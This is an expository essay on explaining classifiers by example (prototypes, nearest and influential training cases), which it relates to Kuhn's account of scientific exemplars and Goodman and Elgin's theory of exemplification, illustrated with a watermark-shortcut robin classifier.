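# Explaining classifiers by example: prototypes, nearest training cases and the role of exemplars in science

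## What it means to explain a classification by example

Example-based explanation methods account for a machine-learning model's output by showing people concrete cases. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. In an example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a doctor who asks why a classifier classified a tumour as malignant might see earlier tumours that the model treats as similar. Other methods would give the doctor a rule or a list of weighted features.

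Developers train a classifier on inputs that already have labels, called training cases. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs match those labels as well as possible. In a deep neural network, the input passes through many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer turns the list it receives into a probability for each class, and the network outputs the most probable class. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, use the term latent representation for the list that enters the last layer. The space of such lists is called the latent space. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel can be close together in this space if the network has learned to treat them alike.

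Anyone with access to the network can print out every parameter, but the printout explains very little. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) points out that possibly millions of operations connect an input to an output. *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence; Mann, 2024) notes that the internal representations develop during training and draw on a large number of image features, probably more than a person can grasp at once. Explaining by example avoids the parameters and shows people cases they can look at.

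### Four things an example can be

A training image shown as an explanation can mean different things, depending on why the method picked it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that draw their examples from the training data rather than generating new ones. Four kinds matter most here.

- A prototype is typical of a class or of a cluster of cases. It answers the question "What do members of this class usually look like?" *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, paraphrases the message as "you were classified like these cases", and describes a companion device, the criticism: a case that the prototypes represent badly. Many methods choose prototypes without consulting the model at all, as Poché and colleagues point out, and then the answer concerns the data more than the classifier.
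- A nearest case is the training case most similar to the input. It answers "Which earlier case does this one resemble?", and the answer holds only for the neighbourhood of that input.
- An influential case is one whose removal from the training data would noticeably change the model or one of its predictions. It answers "Which training cases made the model behave like this?" *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists the main technique, influence functions, as a tool for debugging data. An influential case may be one that makes the model worse.
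- A matching part is a patch of a training image that resembles a patch of the input. It answers "What in this picture looks like what in that one?" The head of a bird in a new photograph might match the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in an old one.

The same training image can fill several of these roles, so what a viewer should conclude from it depends on why the method chose it. The viewer may infer something about the origin of the model's behaviour if the method chose the image as influential, but not if it chose the image as a prototype.

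### A worked example with two cases

The nearest-neighbour rule is the plainest way of classifying by example: find the training case closest to the input, and give the input that case's class. Take a classifier with two stored cases, each described by two numbers. Case A belongs to class X and lies at (5, 8). Case B belongs to class Y and lies at (7, 5). The new input lies at (5, 5). With ordinary straight-line distance,

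d(x, z) = √[(x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)²],

the input is 3 away from A and 2 away from B. B is nearer, the output is Y, and the explanation reads: this input is a Y because it resembles B, which is a Y.

Doubling the first feature, as happens when someone records a length in half-centimetres instead of centimetres, moves the input to (10, 5), A to (10, 8) and B to (14, 5). A is still 3 away from the input, but B is now 4 away, so the output is X and the explanation cites A. The cases, their labels and the rule have stayed the same. Multiplying the first feature by any factor above 1.5 has this effect, because the gap of 2 between the input and B then grows past 3.

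An explanation by example therefore depends on the measure of similarity. A listener learns little from "It resembles B" without knowing what counts as resemblance, and Hüllermeier argues that default measures such as straight-line distance typically do not define this meaningfully. Some features matter more than others, and the importance of one may depend on the value of another. A measure that accounts for this can become so complex that the user no longer sees why two cases count as similar, and then "she will hardly accept a similar case as an explanation." He adds that the degree of similarity can be hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier sorts academic journals into quality categories, and a journal's B is justified by a similar journal that also has a B. The editor may ask whether the remaining difference between the two is small, or large enough to have earned an A. The distance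 does not help her much, because it is a number on no fixed scale.

In a deep network the difficulty is worse, because the measure itself comes from training. A person can check the arithmetic for (5, 5) and (7, 5). The arithmetic is just as simple for two latent vectors of 512 numbers each, but the numbers do not correspond to named features, and knowing that the vectors are close does not show what the two images have in common.

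Researchers faced this problem well before deep learning. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI whose programs analyse a new problem, retrieve relevant old cases, select the most similar ones and build a solution from them. HYPO, an early program presented in Kevin Ashley's 1987 dissertation, used legal precedents to generate arguments about trade secret disputes. It compared disputes along hand-built "dimensions", such as how far the plaintiff had already disclosed the secret, and a lawyer could read and contest these dimensions. Rissland (2006), in *AI and Similarity*, wanted all systems to be this open, and complained that few could explain the model of similarity behind a conclusion and say why it was the appropriate one for the problem.

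### Built-in comparisons and explanations added afterwards

In the worked example, B determined the output, so citing B describes how the classifier reached it. Many classifiers don't compare the input with training cases. For example, a model might output Y whenever the first number exceeds 6, and X otherwise. This model classifies both A and B correctly, but it assigns (5, 5) to X even though the nearest training case is still B, a Y. Citing B would not explain this decision, because B played no part in it and has a different class. Poché and colleagues warn that such contradictions can confuse users.

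An explanation added to a finished model in this way is called post hoc. Hüllermeier describes the nearest-neighbour rule in this role as a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the real model, and defends it on the grounds that most learning methods tend to put similar inputs in the same class. This tendency has exceptions near every boundary between classes, where people are also most likely to want an explanation.

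A better surrogate takes its measure of similarity from the model. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained network or decision tree itself to find the training cases most similar to the one in question. For a deep network, this means searching for neighbours in the latent space. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) instead estimated which features mattered to the black-box model around the given input before retrieving cases. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, still reported shortcomings in simply supplying the nearest neighbour, including that the case's relevance may not be clear to the user.

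The alternative is to build the comparison into the classifier. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image network that scores how closely patches of the input match stored prototypical patches and computes its output from a weighted combination of those scores. They stress that its explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc." The cited prototypes therefore contribute to the decision, but a viewer may see a different similarity from the one the network scored, because the network compares latent vectors rather than pictures.

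Lipton acknowledges that post hoc methods have the practical advantage of working on an opaque model as it is, without reducing its accuracy. But he cautions that developers who tune explanations to please users may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Explaining why a classifier labels certain images "robin" is different from explaining what makes a bird a robin. Mann separates the two by treating the target of explanation as the class of images that the classifier labels "robin", which can differ from the class of actual robins. A network may respond to a typical background, or to a watermark, in which case a good explanation would identify the watermark and teach nothing about birds. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls the two aims "model understanding" and "phenomenon understanding",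 and observes that computer scientists tend to pursue the first and domain scientists the second.

Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. An explanation that justified a low score by showing earlier asthmatic patients who recovered could have been accurate about the model, but a doctor who read it as evidence that asthma protects people would have been dangerously wrong.

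Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a better model and a better explanation would still not support a claim about mechanism. In their account, an explanation approximates a model, and the model approximates a phenomenon. Researchers can compare the explanation with the model and the model's predictions with outcomes, but even perfect agreement in both comparisons would not show how the phenomenon produces those outcomes. Oh and Jin do accept that a reliable model justifies belief in its predictions, and that an explanation can suggest hypotheses once outside theory or experiment gives it some support.

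Their argument applies to post hoc methods in general, so it should hold for examples as well. Examples may even make the mistake easier, because a photograph of a robin is also evidence about robins, while a weight on a pixel is plainly a fact about a model.

### Terms for judging an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers can rarely measure it directly, so they test for its absence. Hanawa and colleagues ranked training images by similarity to a test image, once with a trained network and once with a network whose parameters were random. A measure that produces nearly the same ranking both times does not depend on the model, so it cannot be faithful to it. Distances between raw inputs failed this test, as expected, because they do not use the model. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity (which compares the directions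 of two vectors) passed when applied to the last hidden layer. Passing is a minimum requirement, since it shows only that the measure depends on the model in some way.

An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits it receives the same decision. "It lies close to B" is not sufficient, even in the two-case example. The point (6, 6.7) is about 1.97 from B, slightly closer than the original input was, yet the unscaled rule gives it class X because A is only 1.64 away. A user who learned from the first explanation that things this near to B are Ys would wrongly predict Y for this point. Of the methods Mann reviews, Anchors comes closest to sufficiency. It finds feature values that make a given classification highly probable, but not certain.

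In experiments, simulatability means how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing explanations. *Proto-lm* (2023), a study of prototypes in language models, measured it as the percentage of model outputs that human annotators could replicate. Lipton uses the word more strictly, for models whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it in nearly the same way. By this stricter standard, a nearest-neighbour classifier is simulatable with two stored cases but not with a million, although it follows the same rule in both cases and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts its procedure as clear.

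Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Examples carry this risk because the display can look the same whether or not the output is correct. If the input at (5, 5) is really an X, the display still shows B and its label Y. Hanawa and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people are more confident in predictions shown with similar cases than in those shown with contributing features, but the extra confidence is useful only if it drops when the model is wrong.

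Researchers apply the same standards to feature attribution, the main alternative to explaining by example. Feature attribution assigns a weight to each feature or pixel, and researchers often display the weights as a heatmap over the image.

### The word "exemplar"

Broadly, an exemplar is a concrete case used as a standard for judging other cases. The word has narrower meanings in several fields. In psychology, the exemplar view holds that people represent a category by the members they remember, while the prototype view holds that they rely on a typical case or a summary. For Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, an exemplar is a solved problem that a scientific community shares and from which its students learn to see new problems as similar. The philosopher Catherine Elgin applies the word to "anything that exemplifies", meaning anything that both has a feature and refers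 to it, as a paint sample does with its colour. Mann builds on Elgin but reserves "exemplar" for examples that someone has chosen or designed so that viewers can tell which features matter, and calls the rest samples. By her standard, an unannotated training photograph will often be only a sample, though a psychologist might call it an exemplar.

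## How scientists learn from exemplars

Kuhn relied heavily on the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and one commentator found at least twenty-two senses of it in the book. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, presented in 1969, Kuhn reduced these to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific specialty share, from equations to preferred analogies. In the narrow sense, which he considered more fundamental and renamed "exemplar", it is one of the group's shared solved problems. His postscript to the book, written the same year, gives the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Keplerian orbits as exemplars that all physicists learn.

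Philosophers of science had mostly ignored the problems that students solve. They assumed that a student first learns a theory and some rules for applying it, and then practises. Kuhn objected that physics students regularly report reading a chapter, understanding it perfectly, and then being unable to solve the problems at the end, usually because they cannot set up the equations. The difficulty goes away when a student sees, with or without a teacher's help, that the new problem is like one she has already met.

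Newton's second law, f = ma, shows what the chapter leaves out. Kuhn calls it a law-sketch, because physicists apply mathematics to a different version of it in each kind of problem. For a body in free fall it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²,

for a simple pendulum it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²,

and for two coupled oscillators it becomes a pair of equations, one of which is

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d).

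In free fall the force is the whole weight. In the pendulum it is only the part of the weight that acts along the arc, and in the oscillators it depends on the positions of both bodies. A student cannot tell from the symbols f = ma which forces to pick out. Listing more versions of the law would not help much, since physicists would still need a way to match versions to problems. They often agree on the right version for a problem that none of them has seen before.

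### From Galileo's slope to Bernoulli's tank

Kuhn's historical example is a chain of three solved problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on another slope, however steep. He learned to see the rolling ball as similar to a pendulum with all its mass at one point, which also swings up to the height it fell from.

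Christiaan Huygens wanted to find the length of the point pendulum that would keep time with a real pendulum, such as a swinging rod, which has mass all along its length. He imagined the rod as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums, joined by bonds that could be released at any moment of the swing. Once free, each point would rise as high as its own speed allowed, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

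In modern notation, let the rod have mass M, with parts of mass mᵢ at distances rᵢ from the pivot and its centre of gravity at distance c. When the rod turns at angular speed ω, each part moves at speed rᵢω and could rise by (rᵢω)²/2g. The centre of gravity has fallen by cq, where q depends only on the angles of the swing, so

cq = Σmᵢrᵢ²ω² / 2gM.

For a point pendulum of length L, the same reasoning gives Lq = L²ω²/2g. The two pendulums swing together if L = Σmᵢrᵢ² / Mc. For a uniform rod hanging from one end, L is two-thirds of the rod's length.

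Daniel Bernoulli then found a way to treat water flowing from a hole in a tank like Huygens's pendulum. In a very short time, the centre of gravity of the water in the tank and the jet sinks slightly. Bernoulli imagined each particle then moving upwards separately, as high as its speed would carry it, and he equated the resulting rise of the centre of gravity with its descent. If the tank is wide and has a small hole at depth h, a small mass m leaving at speed v has the same effect as moving m from the surface down to the hole. The descent contributes mh and the rise mv²/2g, so v = √(2gh), or about 4.4 metres per second at a depth of one metre.

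All three solutions use the same law, which writers of the period usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn thinks these words would have meant almost nothing to someone who did not know the problems. They would first have to learn to recognise an actual descent and a potential ascent in a slope, a rod or a tank. A tank of water looks nothing like a pendulum, so a measure of similarity based on appearance would never have grouped them.

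Bernoulli extended Huygens's solution rather than copying it. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, explains the difference using Latin conjugation. A student who knows *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* mechanically, but Kuhn thought scientific paradigms were more like precedents in common law.

### Swans, geese and ducks

Scientific cases are complicated, so Kuhn isolates the process by imagining a child learning to name birds. Johnny, who can already recognise birds, is walking through a zoo with his father, who points to a swan and names it. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him that it is a goose. He is right about the next bird he calls a swan, but the next one he calls a goose is a duck, and his father corrects him again. After a few more rounds, Johnny identifies all three kinds as well as his father does, although he may be unable to define a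 swan.

Kuhn suggests that the walk has reprogrammed part of how Johnny's nervous system processes what he sees. Features such as the length and curve of the neck now stand out and others have receded, so the birds form three separate clusters. Johnny has also learned a fact about nature, that no birds fall between these clusters as a swan-goose would.

A philosopher could try to replace Johnny's sense of likeness with rules, which would mean drawing a line around each cluster. If the lines lie close to the birds Johnny has seen, they may exclude the next swan. If the areas inside the lines fill the whole space, the rules give names to birds that do not exist and no longer show that the gaps between clusters are empty. Lines in between work for a while, but each new bird may change the shape of a cluster and force someone to redraw its line. Kuhn concludes that Johnny gains nothing from the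 lines.

He gives a parallel from physics, in which a philosopher wants a rule for the term "resistance" in Ohm's law, I = V/R. If resistance means voltage divided by current, the law is true by definition, but if it means the result of a measurement with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring resistance, the law is a claim about nature. Both rules fit everything physicists have done so far. Then an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone before, and the ratio of voltage to current begins to change. She has found a deviation from Ohm's law under the bridge rule, but under the ratio rule she has found that resistance varies with voltage. The past cases did not determine which rule physicists were following, or whether they were following either.

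Kuhn still thinks rules are sometimes needed. If Johnny met a series of birds that bridged the gap between swans and geese, he would have to divide them by definition. According to a footnote in the postscript, people can recognise members of a natural family immediately only if the gap between families is empty. This limits what Kuhn's account can offer for classifiers, because their classes may have no gap between them.

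### Kuhn's computer model

Kuhn thought that a computer could simulate Johnny's afternoon. The machine would receive each stimulus as a string of n digits and apply a separate transformation to each digit. This would place the stimulus at a point in an n-dimensional "quality space", where distance represents similarity. Different transformations produce different clusters, just as doubling one feature changed which stored case was nearest in the earlier two-case example. If the programmer specified which stimuli belonged together and which apart, the machine could find suitable transformations itself, provided that the stimuli could form clusters at all.

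A neural network learns its latent space in broadly the same way, from labelled cases. Kuhn's machine is simpler because it transforms each digit separately, whereas a deep network combines many features over many layers. Kuhn reported no results. In the paper he says he is in the early stages of the experiment, and in the postscript he mentions the program but declines to discuss it. His sketch makes it plausible that a mechanical process could learn similarity from labelled cases without explicit criteria, but it is not evidence that children or physicists learn this way.

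### Normal science as case-based reasoning

Kuhn called everyday research within a shared paradigm "normal science". Nickles (2009), in *Normal Science*, interprets it as case-based reasoning, the approach that HYPO applied to legal precedents. The cases are solved problems, and a new solution joins them if it is distinctive enough. On this reading, research can be routine without following a method, because scientists model their work on earlier cases rather than general rules. According to Nickles, this also answers the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how people can recognise what they are looking for if they do not already know it. An exemplar shows them in advance roughly what a solution would look like.

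Nickles takes his evidence from the history of AI. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, used general rules and could handle only well-defined, highly constrained problems. Builders of the later "expert systems" tried to get more specific rules from specialists. Some specialists struggled to supply any, and others gave rules that seemed to be after-the-fact rationalisations or that contradicted the rules they had just given for a different problem. Sets of exemplary problems were much easier to get, and textbook writers had long been compiling them.

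This history is equally consistent with Kuhn's claim that experts do not consciously work from rules and with the idea that they follow rules they cannot state. Critics similarly suggest that case-based programs may contain hidden rules in their procedures for indexing and retrieving cases. According to Nickles, advocates of these programs accept this to some degree but insist that the cases remain primary. Kuhn did not deny that laws might operate at the neural level in people. Nickles adds that such laws would probably be too complex to guide anyone. Knowing the laws of mechanics in detail would not have helped the baseball player Willie Mays hit a curve ball.

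Nickles criticizes Kuhn for never specifying exactly what an exemplar is or how it relates to the sense of similarity it produces. Nearly all the exemplars in Kuhn's book are successes, although people also learn from failures. It is also unclear whether experts keep their exemplars. A growing library of cases eventually slows a computer program down, and research on memory suggests that people do not store large numbers of intact snapshots. Nickles wonders whether textbook cases become dispensable once they have trained the nervous system.

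If experts stop consulting the exemplars they learned from, they resemble deep networks, which keep only their parameters after training, more than nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare each new case with stored ones. A physicist who cites the conical pendulum to justify a judgement might then be giving an illustration that came to mind afterwards. It would be as uncertain whether the example reflects her actual reasoning as whether a post hoc explanation reflects how a model reached its output.

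### Support from the psychology of concepts

Kuhn drew on the psychology of his time, but *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (Bird, 2012) notes that this side of his book was not well received. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) argues that later research vindicated him. Psychologists, beginning with Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, found that people reliably grade members of a category as better or worse examples. The paper opposes the traditional view that a concept is defined by conditions that all its members and nothing else satisfy. On that view, every member should be an equally good example.

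Andersen and her co-authors then turn to "frames", a way of representing concepts developed by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame for "bird" contains attributes such as colour, beak, neck length and body size, and each attribute can take several values. A goose is one combination of values. The values also constrain one another. Among wild waterfowl, for instance, a long neck goes with a large body. People can use different parts of the frame and still sort the birds identically, so agreeing on which birds are swans does not mean they agree on what makes a bird a swan. A child might go by colour and beak shape, his teacher by beak shape and neck length, and a third person by neck length and body size.

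The frames also show why learners need to meet contrasting categories together, in what Kuhn called contrast sets. Domestic ducks and domestic geese can both be white, so a learner who attends only to what ducks have in common may mistake some geese for ducks. In a note, Andersen and colleagues add that supervised learning in neural networks is very similar to the process Kuhn described.

Their evidence is stronger against definitions than for Kuhn's account of physics. Even against definitions it has a weakness, because people can evidently rank the members of a category that also has a definition. The concepts they list as having graded examples include number concepts, many of which have exact definitions. The evidence gives less support to Kuhn's account because naming waterfowl is much easier than seeing a pendulum in a tank of water. Nickles reports the complaint that it is naive to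 equate a boy's learning to tell ducks from geese with a graduate student's learning to distinguish the spins of electrons.

### Single cases that need not be typical

Johnny can learn from a few swans because they resemble the others. Biologists also use individual cases that are useful even if they aren't typical. Kuhn describes herbaria, the collections of preserved plants that botanists consult, as storehouses of exemplars, and many of their specimens show what a species normally looks like. But a type specimen fixes which species a name refers to. If taxonomists later decide that the species is really two, the name stays with the one that includes the type. The type may be immature, damaged or unusually small, so anyone who took it for an average member of the species could be badly misled.

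A model organism, such as the fruit fly or the laboratory mouse, need not be typical of the species it represents. Biologists value these organisms partly because they breed quickly and are easy to keep. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli emphasise that findings from a model organism do not automatically extend to other species. Researchers need a justification, such as evidence that two species inherited the same biological mechanism from a common ancestor, and a justification for one trait may not hold for another.

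A training image that a method chose for its influence on the model need not be typical either.

### Can a likeness without criteria be wrong?

Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so if scientists cannot say in what respect two problems are alike, it seems that nobody can check or correct their judgement. Critics accused Kuhn of resting science on individual intuition instead of logic and law. In the postscript, Kuhn answers that the members of a successful group have tested these intuitions, share them and pass them on through training, so the intuitions are not individual. He also holds that they can be analysed, and cites his computer program as an attempt to investigate them. He denies only that the analysis would answer the question "Similar with respect to what?"

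Kuhn also distinguishes perception from the deliberate interpretation that may follow it. Someone sees her mother entering a shop, then notices the woman's red hair and realises she is a stranger. People can apply criteria at this later stage and overturn what they thought they saw.

Kuhn's reply is convincing for individual judgements. Johnny's father corrects him without stating a criterion, and Bernoulli's analogy leads to a speed that an experimenter can measure. Kuhn himself says that a formula found by analogy still needs an empirical check. People can therefore discover that a likeness is wrong without having stated what it consists of. But they need something to check it against, such as a teacher's judgement, an experiment or a second look, because they can't tell from an impression of resemblance alone whether it is right.

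Correcting the shared standard is harder. According to Kuhn, some similarity relations change in a scientific revolution. For example, chemists reclassified metals from compounds to elements. People on opposite sides of such a change cannot settle their dispute by citing definitions, because they learned the disputed words partly from cases. They have to learn each other's usage, as translators do, and may still fail to persuade each other.

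The sociologist Barnes (2002) argues that even routine agreement depends on the group. Textbooks print theoretical predictions beside measurements and present the two as agreeing. Physicists may demand agreement to eight significant figures in spectroscopy but accept a factor of ten for the masses of astronomical objects. The textbook cases set these tolerances, and no algorithm justifies them. Since a printed case cannot settle whether the next discrepancy is an acceptable error or a serious anomaly, scientists must keep extending the precedents together. Barnes attributes their success to their respect for one another. Kuhn thought nature had more influence. He argued that very few ways of seeing are good enough to survive, since a group of nuclear physicists who could not recognise the tracks of alpha particles, for example, would not last long as scientists.

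### Training a scientist and showing a user some cases

Kuhn's account of how physicists learn from cases without rules gives limited support to the idea that users of a classifier can do the same, because much of what makes exemplars effective for a student is missing when a program displays a few training images beside its output.

A student solves many problems during her training, and they get harder as she advances. Kuhn thinks she acquires much of her knowledge by working them out herself. The user of a classifier usually sees a few cases once and can only look at them. If all of them come from the predicted class, the user also lacks a contrast set. For example, seeing three swans beside a photograph of a swan does not show her how the model distinguishes swans from geese.

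She also gets no correction. Johnny's first guesses were wrong, and he improved because his father corrected him. A user who concludes from three images that a network responds to beaks may never find out that it responds to water. To correct her, someone would have to ask her to predict the model's output for new images and then show her what the model did. Otherwise, as with the philosopher and Ohm's law, several rules fit the cases she has seen, and they may give different predictions for the next one.

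Johnny's father could correct him because he already sorted birds as the rest of the community did. No community shares a particular network's measure of similarity, so people can check their understanding of it only against the network's behaviour. They may not be able to learn it at all. According to Nickles, normal science requires that people can perceive the patterns in nature, but ordinary training does not require that people can perceive the patterns in a latent space.

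Expert users have a different difficulty, because they may assume that the network relies on the same resemblances they see. Kuhn describes a layman and a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, where the layman sees droplets and the physicist sees the tracks of electrons and alpha particles. Similarly, a radiologist comparing two X-rays sees the resemblance she was trained to see. Even if her labels all matched the network's, she and the network could be using different features, as the child and his teacher did with the birds.

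Johnny's closest counterpart is the network, which receives many labelled cases and corrections during training. The user sees only a few of these cases, after training has ended.

She could in principle learn the same way, by predicting the model's output for many contrasting inputs and being corrected each time. If Kuhn is right, and if people can perceive the patterns that the network uses, she might learn to anticipate its decisions without learning to explain them. A doctor with this skill could predict when the classifier would label a tumour malignant, but she might be no more able to tell a patient why than Johnny is to explain how he recognises swans.

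## What an example must show to give understanding

A user who sees three training images beside a classifier's output has nobody to correct her if she misreads them, so the images, or whatever accompanies them, must show which of their features matter. Philosophers of art were studying how examples do this decades before anyone displayed training images, and they began with cloth samples.

### The tailor's swatch

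In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman discussed the swatches in a tailor's booklet. A customer learns the colour, weave and pattern of a cloth from a swatch, but she doesn't expect her suit to share the swatch's size, shape or frayed edges. The swatch has all these properties, but in a tailor's shop it refers only to the colour, weave and pattern. Goodman called this relation exemplification, and *Goodman's Metaphorical Exemplification* sums it up as "possession plus reference."

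An example must have the feature it exemplifies and also refer to it. Elgin (2011) notes in *Making Manifest* that a swatch of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed, because it isn't herringbone tweed. Words and other conventional signs, by contrast, can stand for things without sharing their features. In a case from Mann, someone can declare that a pencil stands for a robin, but that does not make the pencil an example of one. It could at most exemplify a feature it shares with robins, such as the exact red of the breast. Having a feature without referring to it isn't enough either. When a photograph of a robin in a birch tree is used as an example of birches, it is not an example of robins, although it still shows one.

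The features an example refers to may be hard to notice. In Elgin's example, a factory process exemplifies a barely detectable vulnerability to sabotage to a safety inspector, though the most obvious thing about the process may be its noise. The features also don't need names, since a physical therapist can demonstrate a movement too fine for her to describe. This matters for neural networks, which may rely on features that nobody has a word for.

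An example refers to only some of its features, so people can misread it by picking the wrong features or by taking the right ones too broadly or too narrowly. The same fabric swatch can exemplify herringbone in general or one particular brown and blue herringbone. People also have to work out which other things the example represents. Elgin says an example "typifies" the group of all and only the things that share the features it exemplifies. A naturalist who points out poison ivy hopes his companions will recognise the next plant, but they may wonder how closely it has to match and whether leaf size matters.

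A training image that a program retrieves to explain a network is more like a mine inspector's air sample than a tailor's swatch. The tailor knows in advance what his swatches show, but the inspector takes a sample to find out which gases are in the mine. The inspector also has to know whether the sample represents the whole mine or only the air at one depth, which depends on how he took it.

### Arrows, contrasts and clutter

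Elgin's later book *True Enough* (2017), which Mann draws on, sorts the features of an example into three groups. Exemplified features are the ones the example refers to. Scaffolding features help viewers find the exemplified features, like the small arrows in Roger Tory Peterson's field guides that point to a bird's distinctive markings. Inert features, such as the typeface of the caption, are irrelevant. A feature's group depends on how the example is used, so a robin's red breast is inert in a picture that exemplifies birch trees.

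Elgin calls making this sorting clear "stage setting". An ornithologist can point to the breast, or put the robin beside a red-breasted flycatcher to make the differences stand out. She can also choose a typical bird whose markings are easy to see. Where no natural object is clear enough, someone can make an example, such as a paint company's card, which shows a colour and almost nothing else. In *Making Manifest* Elgin remarks that the radiation in nuclear reactors is a brilliant blue, but that a paint company would be ill advised to send customers to see it there.

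Peterson preferred drawings to photographs for the same reason. A photograph depends on the light, the angle, the film and luck, while an artist can combine many sightings, show the markings clearly and "delete unnecessary clutter."

### Mann's argument

Mann applies these ideas to image classifiers. She focuses on understanding why a particular classifier assigns certain images to a particular class. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion.

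1. Understanding this includes being able to judge whether the classifier would put a new image in the class.
2. An example gives a viewer this ability only if she can tell which of its features count and which other images share them.
3. An ordinary training image has countless features, and the methods that display such images do little to mark the ones the classifier uses.
4. Such displays therefore risk leaving the viewer unable to judge new images, or confident in the wrong judgements.

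The first premise draws on a common view in epistemology that someone who understands a thing can reason about similar and hypothetical cases. Mann does not claim that understanding consists only of this ability, so the premise is better for showing that someone lacks understanding than for proving that they have it. Mann also allows for degrees of understanding. In some settings, it may be enough to judge typical images correctly but not outliers.

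The second premise is defensible if "tell" requires only that the viewer's judgement follows the features that matter, whether or not she can name them. Elgin's example of the physical therapist suggests this reading. If "tell" meant "state", the premise would be false, as Johnny's skill with swans shows.

In defending the third premise, Mann is too generous in thinking that the methods make it fairly clear that the images represent typical members of the class, even if they leave it unclear which features matter. She treats influential cases as another way of finding typical images, but influential cases need not be typical. Prototypes chosen without consulting the model may also be typical of the data without being typical of what the classifier accepts. A viewer can therefore be wrong about the group as well as the features, which strengthens Mann's conclusion.

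### The robin and the watermark

In Mann's robin case, the viewer knows what robins look like and assumes the images exemplify features of the bird, but the model may be responding to a watermark or a background.

Suppose that nearly all the robin images in the training data came from one photographer, who put a watermark in the corner of each one. The classifier has learned to output "robin" whenever it detects the watermark. The display shows three watermarked robins, and the viewer thinks the classifier relied on the red breast. The comparison below shows how this mistake affects her predictions of the classifier's output for four kinds of new image.

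| New image | Viewer expects | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robin with watermark | Robin | Robin |
| Robin without watermark | Robin | Not robin |
| Sparrow with watermark | Not robin | Robin |
| Sparrow without watermark | Not robin | Not robin |

She predicts the classifier's output correctly for watermarked robins and unmarked sparrows, but not for the other two kinds of image. If 96 of the next 100 images are watermarked robins or unmarked sparrows, she will predict 96 outputs correctly and feel that she understands the classifier. An explanation would have been most useful for the other four, because the classifier gets all of them wrong.

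More images of the same kind would not help her, since every watermarked robin fits both explanations. Her knowledge of birds makes the watermark easier to miss, because it gives her a plausible answer before she has looked at the corners. If the classifier relied on the background instead, that would be even harder to detect. If all three robins were standing on lawns, she might notice the grass and think only that robins like lawns.

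Stage setting could correct her mistake. Someone could highlight the watermark in the corner, or show one of the robins again with the watermark painted out and the new output beside it. But stage setting makes an explanation easier to read without making it faithful to the model. An arrow pointing to the breast would also be stage setting, and it would entrench her mistake. An ornithologist places the arrows in a field guide, but a program usually has to place them for a network. If the program measures the model's behaviour badly, clearer arrows make a false explanation easier to believe.

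### Photographs, heatmaps and synthetic images

Mann holds that samples and exemplars differ in degree, depending on how much stage setting the viewer still needs. A clear enough photograph can be an exemplar. Most of the methods she reviews produce samples.

In Mann's view, prototype sets are samples, with or without criticisms, and so are influential cases and the training images that most strongly activate a chosen unit of the network. Showing several images is useful because no single bird can have upperparts that are grey, olive and brown, but every added photograph also adds inert features of its own. Mann grants that such displays may work well enough in many cases, and objects only that they are not ideal.

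Heatmaps give more guidance on how to read an example, because the coloured overlay, or the mask over the less important areas, separates the parts of the image that mattered from the parts that didn't. However, most heatmaps explain the classification of one image, and it is often unclear which other images the explanation applies to. They also mark regions instead of features, so a highlighted breast could mean that the network uses its colour, its texture or its outline. No highlighted region can show that the network responds to the brightness of the whole picture. Mann adds that experiments have found some heatmap methods insufficiently sensitive to what the classifier does.

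An Anchors explanation comes with a range of images for which it should hold, which is an advance. But the anchor is a patch of the original image, and a viewer may not know how closely a new image has to match it. The naturalist's companions had the same difficulty with poison ivy.

Mann thinks feature visualisation comes closest to producing exemplars. A program generates an image, rather than selecting one, by adjusting it until a unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. If the unit is the output for "robin", the image should mainly contain things the network associates with robins. It should have few inert features, for the same reason that a paint card has few. With loose constraints, however, the program tends to produce surreal pictures containing parts of several birds from distorted perspectives. Tighter constraints make the pictures look natural but bring back features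 that merely tend to occur together, so the viewer again has to guess which ones matter.

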